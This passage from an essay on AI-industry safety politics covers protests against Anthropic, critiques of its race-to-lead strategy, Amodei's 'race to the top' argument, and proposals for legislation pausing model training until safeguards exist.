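Critics had attacked Anthropic even before the second essay appeared. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day it went public, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI). A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. OpenAI has faced similar doubts. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, remarked sarcastically that Altman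 might be in a position to act on his concern.

Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind Anthropic's steps as well as to their size. By trying to lead, Anthropic encourages other companies to copy its safety practices, but it also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade if the practices are inadequate, especially since Anthropic could influence rivals from second place. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field and that his approach would still work to some extent if Anthropic were behind, but he thinks it works better when Anthropic leads.

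Amodei answers the complaint about size by saying that the steps are meant to lead to common rules. He calls this a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a careful practice is possible and rivals adopt it because they compete for the same staff and customers. For example, he asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice influenced their choice. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them this.

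Events in the autumn offer some support for this. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and later that month the White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Pachocki linked to Amodei's September essay when he published OpenAI's perplexity scores. But OpenAI also influenced Anthropic, since it had disclosed a training pause before Anthropic did. Both companies had frightening incidents that summer, which could have led them to similar measures independently.

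A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. The commenter argued that if things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, but a 60 percent chance when somebody else does, then stopping alone would make the world less safe. But any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can make the same argument, so all of them could keep going even if a joint slowdown would make everyone safer.

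Amodei wants legislation to solve that problem. According to Johnson, Amodei would accept limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, but he prefers a rule that blocks the training or deployment of new models until developers have suitable safeguards. He thinks such a rule would reward companies for making their technology safer. A federal center could decide when a pause was necessary.

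Under that rule, a developer with better safeguards could move sooner, but better protection for hospitals would matter only if the center took it into account. Democrats had just won a majority in the House of Representatives, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority.
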